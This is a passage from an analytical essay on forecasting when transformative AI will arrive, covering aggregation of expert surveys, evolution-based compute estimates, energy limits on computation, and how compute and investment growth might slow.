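| 40% | 20% | After 2100, or never |

The 40% is also only approximate because the product of two medians does not necessarily equal the median of each person's product. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 60% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 30%, 60% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it comes this century. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 28.5%, 48% and 30%, so the median is 30%. If the first and third panellists swapped their conditional chances (30% and 50%), both medians would stay the same, but the median chance of AGI by 2050 would be 47.5%. Calculating the exact median requires both numbers from each person.

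### From a model's output to an overall view

Models of AI progress also give conditional answers, because they don't account for factors their builders left out. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then working with Epoch AI, explained how he used such a model to form his own view. He centred his estimate of the compute needed to train TAI with 2023 algorithms on about 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. His main test for TAI was world output rising more than 30% above its previous yearly peak. He thought TAI would probably arrive within 15 years, assuming no substantial delays and no disaster such as a war.

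He then allowed for regulation, other delays and the possibility that the model was wrong. That moved his median to about 2045 and gave the distribution a tail of many decades, though the most likely year was still 2029.

Barnett's first adjusted forecast gave TAI only a 2% chance before 2030. A reader objected that doubt about a model should raise a number that low, since a model can be wrong in either direction, and Barnett conceded that 3–6% would have been better. The published curve later showed 5% and then 18%, changes he attributed mostly to the limits of the tool he used to draw it.

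Ordinary delays move a forecast's median but add little to its long tail, which comes mostly from what the forecaster would believe if the model were wrong. Suppose a model gives 40% by 2030, 60% by 2040, 97% by 2090 and 98% by 2100. A 30% chance of a ten-year delay lowers the 2040 figure to 54% but barely changes the 2100 one. Now add a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the forecaster would say 30% by 2040 and 50% by 2100, estimates that can't come from the model itself. The 2040 figure falls to 49%, and the chance of a wait beyond 2100 rises from about 2% to 12%.

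The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, faces the same problem. Its original model, described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), used METR's measurements of task length to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas Ord wants to know when transformative AI *will* exist. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he lists confusing "could" with "will" among the common mistakes about timelines. To compare the two forecasts, we'd first have to adjust the AI Futures figures for the chance of deliberate slowdowns and other disruptions.

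### Definitions, deference and past errors

If experts disagree only because they define AGI differently, their disagreement is no reason for a broad distribution over when AGI will arrive under any one definition. Different definitions certainly explain part of the disagreement. Kokotajlo's threshold is about cognitive ability, Ord's requires AI to be doubling the pace of science, and AI Impacts' includes physical work. Averaging the dates for these events doesn't give a distribution for any one of them.

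But a shared definition doesn't remove the disagreement. Everyone in the Cybernews poll was asked about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech reports that 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Respondents may still have interpreted the definition differently.

That is much harder to say of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. In 2025, a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the total variation across all the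 panel's questions to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. If variation here means variance, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical expert, so a forecaster who adopted a single expert's distribution would be noticeably too confident.

Averaging forecasts can also give some people's evidence too much weight if forecasters have already deferred to one another. Suppose A's own evidence suggests a 90% chance of AGI by 2050 and B's suggests 30%. The average is 60%. But if A has already moved halfway towards B and reports 60%, while B still reports 30%, the average is 45%, and B's evidence gets three-quarters of the weight. Alexander's late tail contains some deference of this kind, so anyone who averages his forecast with those of the people he defers to counts their view twice. If everyone moves the same fraction of the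 way towards the group average, the average doesn't change. Deference distorts it when it runs mostly in one direction, and forecasters rarely state how much deference their published forecasts contain.

Experts can also share evidence without deferring to each other. Alexander and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's time horizons, so their agreement supports early dates less strongly than it would if they had separate evidence.

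Perhaps the most serious objection is that experts have expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in a 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast wait for AI that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

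Forecasters have erred in both directions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, Grace and colleagues found that for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers' predicted dates had moved later by the 2022 and 2023 rounds. People with short timelines have a better recent record. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a group whose median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The group's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. But one good year of benchmark forecasts is weak evidence about 2030 and even weaker evidence about 2100.

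Someone could correct for the slowness of past forecasts by halving every wait in the December 2024 survey. The median for every task would move from 2042 to about 2033. The chance of a date after 2100 would shrink to the chance researchers originally gave to dates after about 2176, so the tail would be thinner but would remain. This correction assumes that researchers overestimate the difficulty of the last missing abilities as much as they overestimated the difficulty of contest mathematics, and there is no record yet to check that against.

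## Would as much computation as evolution used be enough?

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for rerunning evolution covers only the computation done by animals' nervous systems. Engineers would also have to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepted that a rerun would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, but argued that simulating the environment could add many orders of magnitude to the computation required.

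What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees, smells and touches, so a program that simulates evolution has to compute those inputs too. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, needed a simulated board as well as a neural network. A Go board takes almost no computation to simulate, but nobody knows how detailed a world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it. Sempere's examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a whole planet with a detailed atmosphere. For comparison, he mentions a £1.2 billion supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere, which reaches 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

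If that machine ran for all 10^16 seconds of Cotra's evolutionary history, it would perform 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of her total. But a weather model leaves out the objects animals interact with, such as the twigs a crow picks up. Most of the computation in a simulated world would go to the detail around each of a great many animals. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's post, suggested comparing the extra computation for the environment with the computation for the neurons. In his view, an extra 10% would not matter, an equal amount would be concerning, ten times as much would make the estimate a mistake, and ten billion times as much would be a disaster.

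### The price of a simulated planet

One commenter on Sempere's post replied with a rough budget. Cotra's neurons use 10^25 FLOP/s, so another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for their surroundings would raise the total by only 40%, far less than the uncertainty about the number of worms. The Earth's surface measures about 5 × 10^14 square metres:

4 × 10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 5 × 10^14 m² ≈ 10^10 FLOP/s per m²

That would give every 10-by-10-metre square its own computer running at about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly twice what Minecraft needs. The commenter thought this was probably enough. Engineers could also use a smaller planet and move computation to wherever the animals are.

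The budget looks much tighter when divided among animals, since each of Cotra's 10^21 worms would get only 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving every worm 10^11 FLOP/s, equivalent to a modest graphics card, would raise the total by about seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered so much and preferred to spend the budget on larger animals. Ten billion human-sized animals could each have about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

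In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt review the objections to Cotra's figure and consider simulating only what each animal can perceive. This seems reasonable because a worm with about 300 neurons could hardly notice most of what a graphics card can draw. But they point out that it would leave out microorganisms and other life that strongly influenced which animals survived.

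Sempere also doubted that a planet divides neatly into squares. Animals, air and water cross the boundaries, so neighbouring computers would have to exchange information constantly. A program that skips empty regions still needs memory to keep them consistent for any animal that wanders in later.

He also worried about speed, because generations have to be simulated one after another, however many computers are used. To simulate 600 million years of evolution in ten years, a simulation would have to run 60 million times faster than life. A neuron's signal, which lasts about a thousandth of a second, would have to be simulated in 17 trillionths of a second. Light travels only five millimetres in that time, so computers in different parts of a building could not jointly simulate one brain fast enough. The commenter conceded that such a run might take decades even with enough total computation.

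Another problem arises if learning algorithms improve faster than simulations of the world. Cotra allowed for better algorithms reducing the evolution requirement by up to five orders of magnitude, to 10^36 FLOP. If they do this by learning the same things in fewer lifetimes, simulating the world also takes less computation, because it runs for less time. But if each brain simply takes less computation to run, the world still takes 4 × 10^40 FLOP, 40,000 times as much as the brains.

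Cotra had anticipated the general objection. She noted that game-playing programs and the games they play need broadly similar amounts of computation, and she thought text or abstract mathematics might be rich enough environments while taking almost no computation to run. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, also thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning could well be more efficient than a copy of nature. Researchers already run small experiments in worlds that take little computation to simulate. In one, described in the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, Walsman and his team let programs with small neural networks mutate and compete on a chessboard-like grid, with no goal except survival.

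But these savings weaken the argument from evolution. Natural selection produced intelligence in the real world, but we don't know that it would on a grid. Each simplification replaces part of what happened with a guess about what was necessary. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about twenty hours trying to estimate how much computation a minimal environment would need and gave up, partly for this reason.

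### How finely to simulate the animals

The compute needed to simulate the neurons also depends on how detailed the simulation must be. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, mostly in insects and other small animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, while one with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Simulating all the neurons for a billion years would take about 3 × 10^44 FLOP with the simple model and 4 × 10^47 with the realistic one. Cotra's estimate is much lower because she allows only about one operation a second for each connection between neurons.

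Some processing in living things doesn't involve neurons. Another commenter on Sempere's post observed that simple organisms solve difficult problems with processes spread across many cells, and gave the immune system as an example of what a simulation might have to include.

A blogger known as Meandering Moose took this objection furthest in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. Learning during a lifetime changes the brain, so it makes sense to count the brain's computation. Evolution changes DNA, and the firing of neurons affects it only by helping or hindering survival, as the beating of a heart does. The blogger therefore proposed simulating everything at the level of molecules. Assuming one FLOP per second for each atom, the post arrives at 10^70 FLOP, but its own inputs give 10^60:

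10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60

Even one FLOP per atom per second is far too little for a molecular simulation, which usually advances in steps of about a femtosecond and so needs 10^15 steps for each simulated second.

| What the rerun includes | Approximate total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's neurons alone | 10^41 |
| Her neurons and a 10^12 FLOP/s computer for every 100 square metres | 1.4 × 10^41 |
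| 10^25 neurons, using a very simple model | 3 × 10^44 |
| 10^25 neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 4 × 10^47 |
| Cotra's neurons and a graphics card for every worm | 10^48 |
| Every atom, at one FLOP per second | 10^60 |

The blogger reasonably doubts that AI will need anything near the last figure. But the computation that evolution used has no single value, because it depends on which parts of nature we think a simulation could leave out.

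Jennifer Lin argued that more computation may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to specify the range of brain designs to search. Evolution tried out a vast range, including networks with complicated feedback and wiring that changes during an animal's life. Engineers would have to write a program that could generate the useful designs. If the program's range leaves out every design that works, the search will fail however long it runs. Ahuja and Schmidt included her objection in their review but could not quantify it.

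### A check based on energy

Living things can't have computed more than their energy supply allowed. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At ordinary temperatures on Earth, the limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, enough for roughly 10^54 erasures over a billion years.

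Ege Erdil used this principle to estimate the computation available to evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he assumed each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures and that real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the limit requires. He also assumed that only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy went to evolution. His estimate was about 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

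Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the energy efficiency of people. They divided the computation a human brain performs by the energy the brain uses, and then by the energy the whole body uses. In their draft, they give upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 using the body's. Their best guesses are much lower, about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

These figures must depend on more than the amount of sunlight and the brain's efficiency. At Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s and the brain's power use of about 20 watts, a joule is enough for 5 × 10^13 FLOP, so a billion years of sunlight would be enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Unless they used a very different figure for the brain, Ahuja and Schmidt must have assumed that only about one part in three million of the energy went into computation. That is quite plausible. Plants store roughly a thousandth of the sunlight,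 and we would get a similar fraction if animals used 1% of that energy and their nervous systems used 3% of the animals' share. But the result then depends mainly on assumptions about how life uses energy.

If those assumptions hold, the two figures limit how much computation animals' nervous systems performed. They are not independent of Cotra's estimate, because both methods depend on how much computation we attribute to a brain. Ahuja and Schmidt cite estimates for the human brain ranging from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

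The figures also don't set an upper limit on what a rerun of evolution would require, since simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself. The atom-by-atom simulation would need more operations than the 10^54 bit erasures that all the sunlight could have powered. And we can't infer from an energy budget how often a planet with that much energy produces intelligence.

### One success on one planet

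Evolution may usually fail to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life and one in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both universes, everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, which is an observation selection effect. If intelligence is as rare as in the second universe, another attempt using 10^41 FLOP would almost certainly fail.

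Philosophers have not settled whether our existence gives us any evidence about this. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all observers of some kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. All of them find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, so our finding the same does not favour either universe. If we add the self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The hypothesis that intelligence evolved on 500 planets would then be favoured by 500 to 1 over the hypothesis that it evolved on only one.

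If we accept the self-indication assumption, the argument from evolution therefore holds almost regardless of the biology. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that the assumption has other consequences that are hard to believe. For instance, under it, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. A bound on compute that depends on it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the assumption.

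But much of the possible luck would not affect engineers. They can start with artificial neurons, so they don't need life to begin or complex cells to evolve. Cotra's count likewise starts with the first nervous systems. Engineers can also leave asteroid impacts out of their simulation. That much computation might still not be enough if intelligence required extraordinary luck after neurons appeared, or if real neurons have some rare and important property that artificial ones lack.

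### Evidence from other animals and from timing

Abilities that evolved outside the human line are better evidence, because we would exist whether or not they had evolved. Suppose echolocation appears on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and we think both equally likely. Finding it on Earth favours the second possibility by 100 to 1. Intelligence in distant relatives is the same kind of evidence, especially when it evolved separately (convergent evolution).

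The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve good memories and tool use. The human lineage split from the crow lineage about 300 million years ago and from the elephant lineage about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Intelligence evolved separately in these lineages, so reaching this level from a worm's nervous system apparently did not take extraordinary luck.

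In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist, the step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be very hard, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible type of brain, which all its descendants inherited. Eyes show how such an inheritance could work. They evolved separately in many lineages, but all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had.

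Crow brains might also be hard to develop into anything more general, just as a chess program's methods don't carry over to other tasks. But we can't conclude much from the absence of a second species with human-level intelligence, because humans took over the niche and drove their closest relatives to extinction.

The timing of evolution offers another clue. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and on the estimate Shulman and Bostrom use, it would stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Suppose intelligence needs *n* "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet's whole habitable life. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period. The share of those planets that finish as early as the Earth did is therefore about

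(4.5/5.6)^*n*

This comes to 52% for three steps, 22% for seven and 1% for twenty. So intelligence probably didn't require dozens of hard steps, although we can't tell from this how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

The 600 million years since the first neurons are more likely to include a hard step. If six hard steps fell at random over the Earth's history, the chance that all of them came before nervous systems is only about 42%. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes a later step less likely, but only for the stages of evolution that those animals also went through.

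Erdil used a model of this kind to estimate how much extra computation the selection effect might require. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows roughly as the *n*th power of the time available, so running a simulation ten times longer makes success about 10^*n* times more likely. He used two estimates from Hanson's work on alien civilisations, that one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands through space and that there are about six hard steps. To make success likely, the run would have to last about 10^(20/6), or 2,000, times longer. The factor is about 50 with twelve steps and nearly five million with three. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he concluded the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude.

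This would raise Cotra's 10^41 to at most 10^47 FLOP. It probably overstates the problem for engineers, since some of the hard steps must have come before neurons. But a single hard step with odds of one in 10^20 would require the full twenty orders of magnitude, and the timing evidence can't rule that out.

### How strong a bound remains

Engineers could avoid a lot of evolution's waste. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection often worked against intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and can take longer to mature. An animal likely to die young gets little benefit from being able to learn. Much of the selection also went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. The direct tests that Cotra suggested could also take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought the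 total reduction in computation could be five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude, and found no good basis for choosing among these.

Modern training methods seem to save a lot of computation compared with evolution. Cotra's comparison with AlphaStar also holds for much larger models. At her estimate of evolution's rate of computation, training Grok 4 took as much computation as about fifty seconds of evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn gave the evolution hypothesis only 3% of the weight in his version of Cotra's model because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

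But these savings are best established for abilities AI systems already have, so a forecaster who expects AI progress to stall can't assume that the missing ability will take equally little computation to learn.

Evolution's computation is therefore not a proven upper bound. Simulating nature faithfully enough to make the historical comparison exact would take vastly more than 10^41 FLOP, and even a perfect copy might need luck. There is still a fairly strong presumption that enough brute force would work, because evidence from other animals makes it less plausible that evolution was extremely lucky, and engineers could avoid much of its waste. The 10^41 figure is only a rough guide, since realistic neurons or richer surroundings could raise it by seven orders of magnitude and a better search could lower it by more than that.

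## Would computing power keep growing if AI progress stalled?

Anyone who uses 10^41 FLOP to limit the date of transformative AI has to believe that some project will eventually be able to perform that many operations. That is 14.3 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4's training run took. At the fivefold yearly growth of recent years, training runs would close the gap in about 20 years, but slower growth changes the answer enormously:

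| Yearly growth of the largest training run | Years from 5 × 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fivefold | 20 |
| Threefold | 30 |
| 50% | 81 |
| 20% | 181 |
| 3%, like an ordinary economy | 1,100 |

The first row is a poor forecast because a run of 10^41 FLOP would need far more energy than anyone could supply by the 2040s.

### How much energy the run would need

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a run of 10^41 FLOP would take about 7 × 10^28 joules, equal to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in some 18,000 years.

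Newer chips do more computation per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses a figure of about 10^13 FLOP per joule for the hardware of its time, which would cut the wait to 2,500 years.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how much further conventional chips can improve. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. Most of a chip's energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them. To avoid too many errors, each switch has to use perhaps ten to a hundred times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. A single operation on 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. The wires probably use even more energy than the transistors, and they improve less when engineers shrink them.

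Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. More precise numbers take more energy, and for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training they put the maximum at 2.9 × 10^14, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The true limit could easily be five times higher or lower. If efficiency kept rising 40% a year, chips would reach the central 16-bit estimate in about fifteen years.

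| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Energy for 10^41 FLOP, in years of 2021 world energy use | In years of all the Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 140 million | 18,000 |
| Best conventional chip, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 690,000 | 86 |
| Best conventional chip, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 43,000 | 5 |
| Chip near the Landauer limit, 8-bit | 3 × 10^19 | 7 | Under 0.001 |

Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) gives a more pessimistic estimate, with conventional chips only about a factor of ten short of their ultimate low-level limits. The slides promote an alternative, reversible computing, in which circuits recover most of the energy that ordinary transistors turn into heat. Such circuits don't have to erase bits, so they could in principle beat even the last row of the table. Ho and colleagues left reversible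 computing out of their estimate because it would require substantially redesigning the hardware.

Physics therefore doesn't rule out 10^41 FLOP, but the limits of conventional chips very nearly do. With all the energy the world uses in a year, the best 16-bit chips could perform about 10^35 FLOP. A trillion dollars would buy the same amount at the lowest price Cotra expected computation to reach. Both limits are a million times too low, and fivefold annual growth would reach them in twelve years.

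The energy limit also casts some doubt on that price. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy about 2 × 10^22 FLOP on the best 16-bit chips the limit allows, even if the chips were free. Cotra's forecast levels off at roughly 10^23 FLOP per dollar, and reaching that level would require less precise arithmetic, cheaper power or a different kind of chip.

Forethought estimates that chips could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient by approaching the Landauer limit. Total chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, if AI's share of electricity rose a hundredfold and solar panels raised the total energy supply 3,000-fold. That supply would require about a third of the sunlight reaching the planet. The combined eleven orders of magnitude would still fall short of 14.3, although a project that used every AI chip in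 the world would start well ahead of Grok 4. Going further would require reversible computing or solar power from space, which Forethought thinks could add another nine orders of magnitude.

### Three inputs that turn compute into dates

Forecasters usually leave these distant limits aside and project three economic inputs. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, Cotra's model multiplies them together:

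effective compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run × gain from better algorithms

In Cotra's forecast, each input grows exponentially at first and then levels off. She allows the price of computation to fall by six orders of magnitude, half as many as it fell between the 1960s and the 2020s. She caps spending at 1% of GDP, about twice the share of American GDP that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each took for about four years. Better algorithms contribute between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the hypothesis.

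Cotra spent much less time on these inputs than on the compute requirements, and regarded the hardware forecast as the least reliable part of her report. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the price of computing power had recently been halving only about every three and a half years. It gives an 80% chance that her hardware milestones are too optimistic. With Cotra's conservative inputs, developers don't get close to the total compute estimated for evolution by 2100. The comment also criticises her for using a single best guess for each input. Allowing for uncertainty would make both very late and very early dates more probable.

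A forecasting tournament provides another set of inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same one in which forecasters underestimated AI's progress at the Mathematical Olympiad. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left her compute requirements unchanged:

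| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for a given result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance of TAI by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
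| Median date | About 2050 | About 2090 |

The most aggressive inputs within the superforecasters' range give a median of about 2065, and the most conservative give a median after 2100. Physical compute, which depends on price and spending, grows about 74% a year with Cotra's figures and 29% with the superforecasters'. Without any caps, closing the gap of 14.3 orders of magnitude would take 59 years at Cotra's rate and 131 years at the superforecasters'.

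The difference in spending growth moved the median most, and the superforecasters have also done worst on spending. By 2023, spending had already exceeded their figure for the end of 2024. At their growth rate, the largest training run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Benjamin Todd updated in September 2026, projects that a run will cost about $6 billion in 2028. Cotra's billion-dollar figure for 2025 looked too high when Hadshar made the comparison, but it was much closer than the superforecasters' figures to where spending was heading.

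The 2090 median is therefore a weak forecast if AI keeps improving. It's more useful for describing a world where AI disappoints, because spending that doubles only every eight years is quite plausible once investors stop expecting a breakthrough.

Compute also explains only part of the superforecasters' doubt about transformative AI. They gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, defining it as AI that leads to a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. Cotra's model, run with the superforecasters' own inputs, gives about 35% by the same year.

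### Investment would fall when the bound was needed

Developers buy more computation because they expect better models to earn more money. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models did when it was written, and will require hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the paper, such spending could be justified if AI can automate a significant share of the economy's tasks. Training one of these models would still take about eleven orders of magnitude less compute than evolution's total compute.

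Investors are also unlikely to commit so much money at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects them to invest, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to invest more. Each tenfold increase in compute also takes longer to build, so they must wait longer to see those earnings. This caution would slow growth even if AI kept improving. If a new generation of models were no better than the last, investors would have little reason to pay for the next one.

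Todd describes how a stall could reduce investment. Once companies had automated every task whose answers are easy to check, revenue would stop growing. Free models would catch up with the best commercial ones and drive down prices. *The case for AGI by 2030*, the article's 2025 version, warned that profit margins would then collapse, making it even harder to pay for training.

*Slowdown After 2028* describes a milder outcome, in which training compute grows three to four times more slowly if AI is not a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Repeating the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. If annual growth in orders of magnitude fell to a quarter of today's rate, compute would still grow about 50% a year. That is fast for most industries, but closing the gap would take 81 years.

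This dependence makes the compute bound less useful than it first appears. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a technical stall, and a 50% chance that evolution-scale compute will be available well before 2100. If that much compute were available, it would have a 90% chance of being enough. Treating the stall and the supply of compute as independent, the forecaster would calculate the chance of a stall that lasts beyond 2100 as

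20% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 11%

But the 50% might be an average of a 60% chance if AI keeps improving and a 10% chance if it stalls. Only the second number matters here, and the answer becomes

20% × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 18%

The numbers are invented, but any forecaster who thinks a stall would reduce investment has to make the same correction. In this example, the bound removes only two of the 20 percentage points instead of nine.

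### Why the yearly chance of AGI may fall after about 2030

Todd argues that AGI is most likely to arrive while its inputs are growing fastest, and that several of those inputs can't keep multiplying for much longer.

Money is currently the easiest resource to find. Todd puts the leading AI companies' revenue at around $100 billion a year, and says it grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and has been growing even faster in 2026. But increasing training compute another hundredfold beyond the runs planned for 2028 would require trillions of dollars.

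Chip production is harder to expand. AI already uses around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips. If that share doubled, AI would use all of it, and production of AI chips could then grow only as fast as TSMC built new factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML, and Todd thinks the supply of these machines might limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, compared with the three- to fivefold growth of recent years.

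Electricity could also become scarce. At current chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40% or more. Todd considers that possible, because power is a small part of the cost of running AI and companies could afford two or three times the current price. But building the power plants takes time, and regulators might block them.

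Steady AI progress also requires an exponentially growing workforce of researchers, because each discovery makes the next one harder. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. Eventually there won't be enough talented people to sustain this growth. Researchers also need computation for their experiments, so a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress.

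If each further order of magnitude of effective compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI, slower growth in effective compute lowers the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of AGI. In this example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, effective compute grows by 0.95 orders of magnitude a year and the yearly chance is just under 10%. If both grow by 50% a year, the yearly chance is 3.6%. The chance is lower because developers try new amounts of compute more slowly, not because the evidence has made AGI look harder.

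The recent data don't yet show such a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that newly sold AI computing power doubles every nine months, which is slower than the surge of 2023 but still very fast. Todd's estimates also imply only a modest fall at first in the annual chance of transformative AI. He gives it a 40% chance of arriving within the next few years, before the slowdown he expects from 2029, and a further 30% chance of arriving before 2036. If the first period runs to the end of 2029, the chance in any given year, assuming it hasn't already arrived, is about 15% in that period and 11% from 2030 to 2035. Most of the fall would have to come after 2035. Todd says his probabilities can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

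A more formal version of the argument comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They model METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, as a function of training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

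Here *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much additional experiments help. Over time, *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E*. If the time horizon is also a power of *A* × *C*, and developers split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

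They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not training method. On a log-log plot, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, but less after a correction for inefficient training.

OpenAI's own projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays the point at which AI completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. AI reaches an 80% success rate on these tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

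This model is a useful guide to a compute slowdown but probably too simple. It assumes that time horizons doubled steadily every seven months from 2019 to 2025, whereas Todd says they began doubling every four months in 2024, when developers started to rely on reinforcement learning. Something other than total compute may have caused that change. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems that do research could speed up algorithmic progress without more chips, which Todd treats as the main way to escape the bottlenecks. This wouldn't help much in a technical stall, because AI would not be good enough to replace human researchers.

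### What could keep computing power growing

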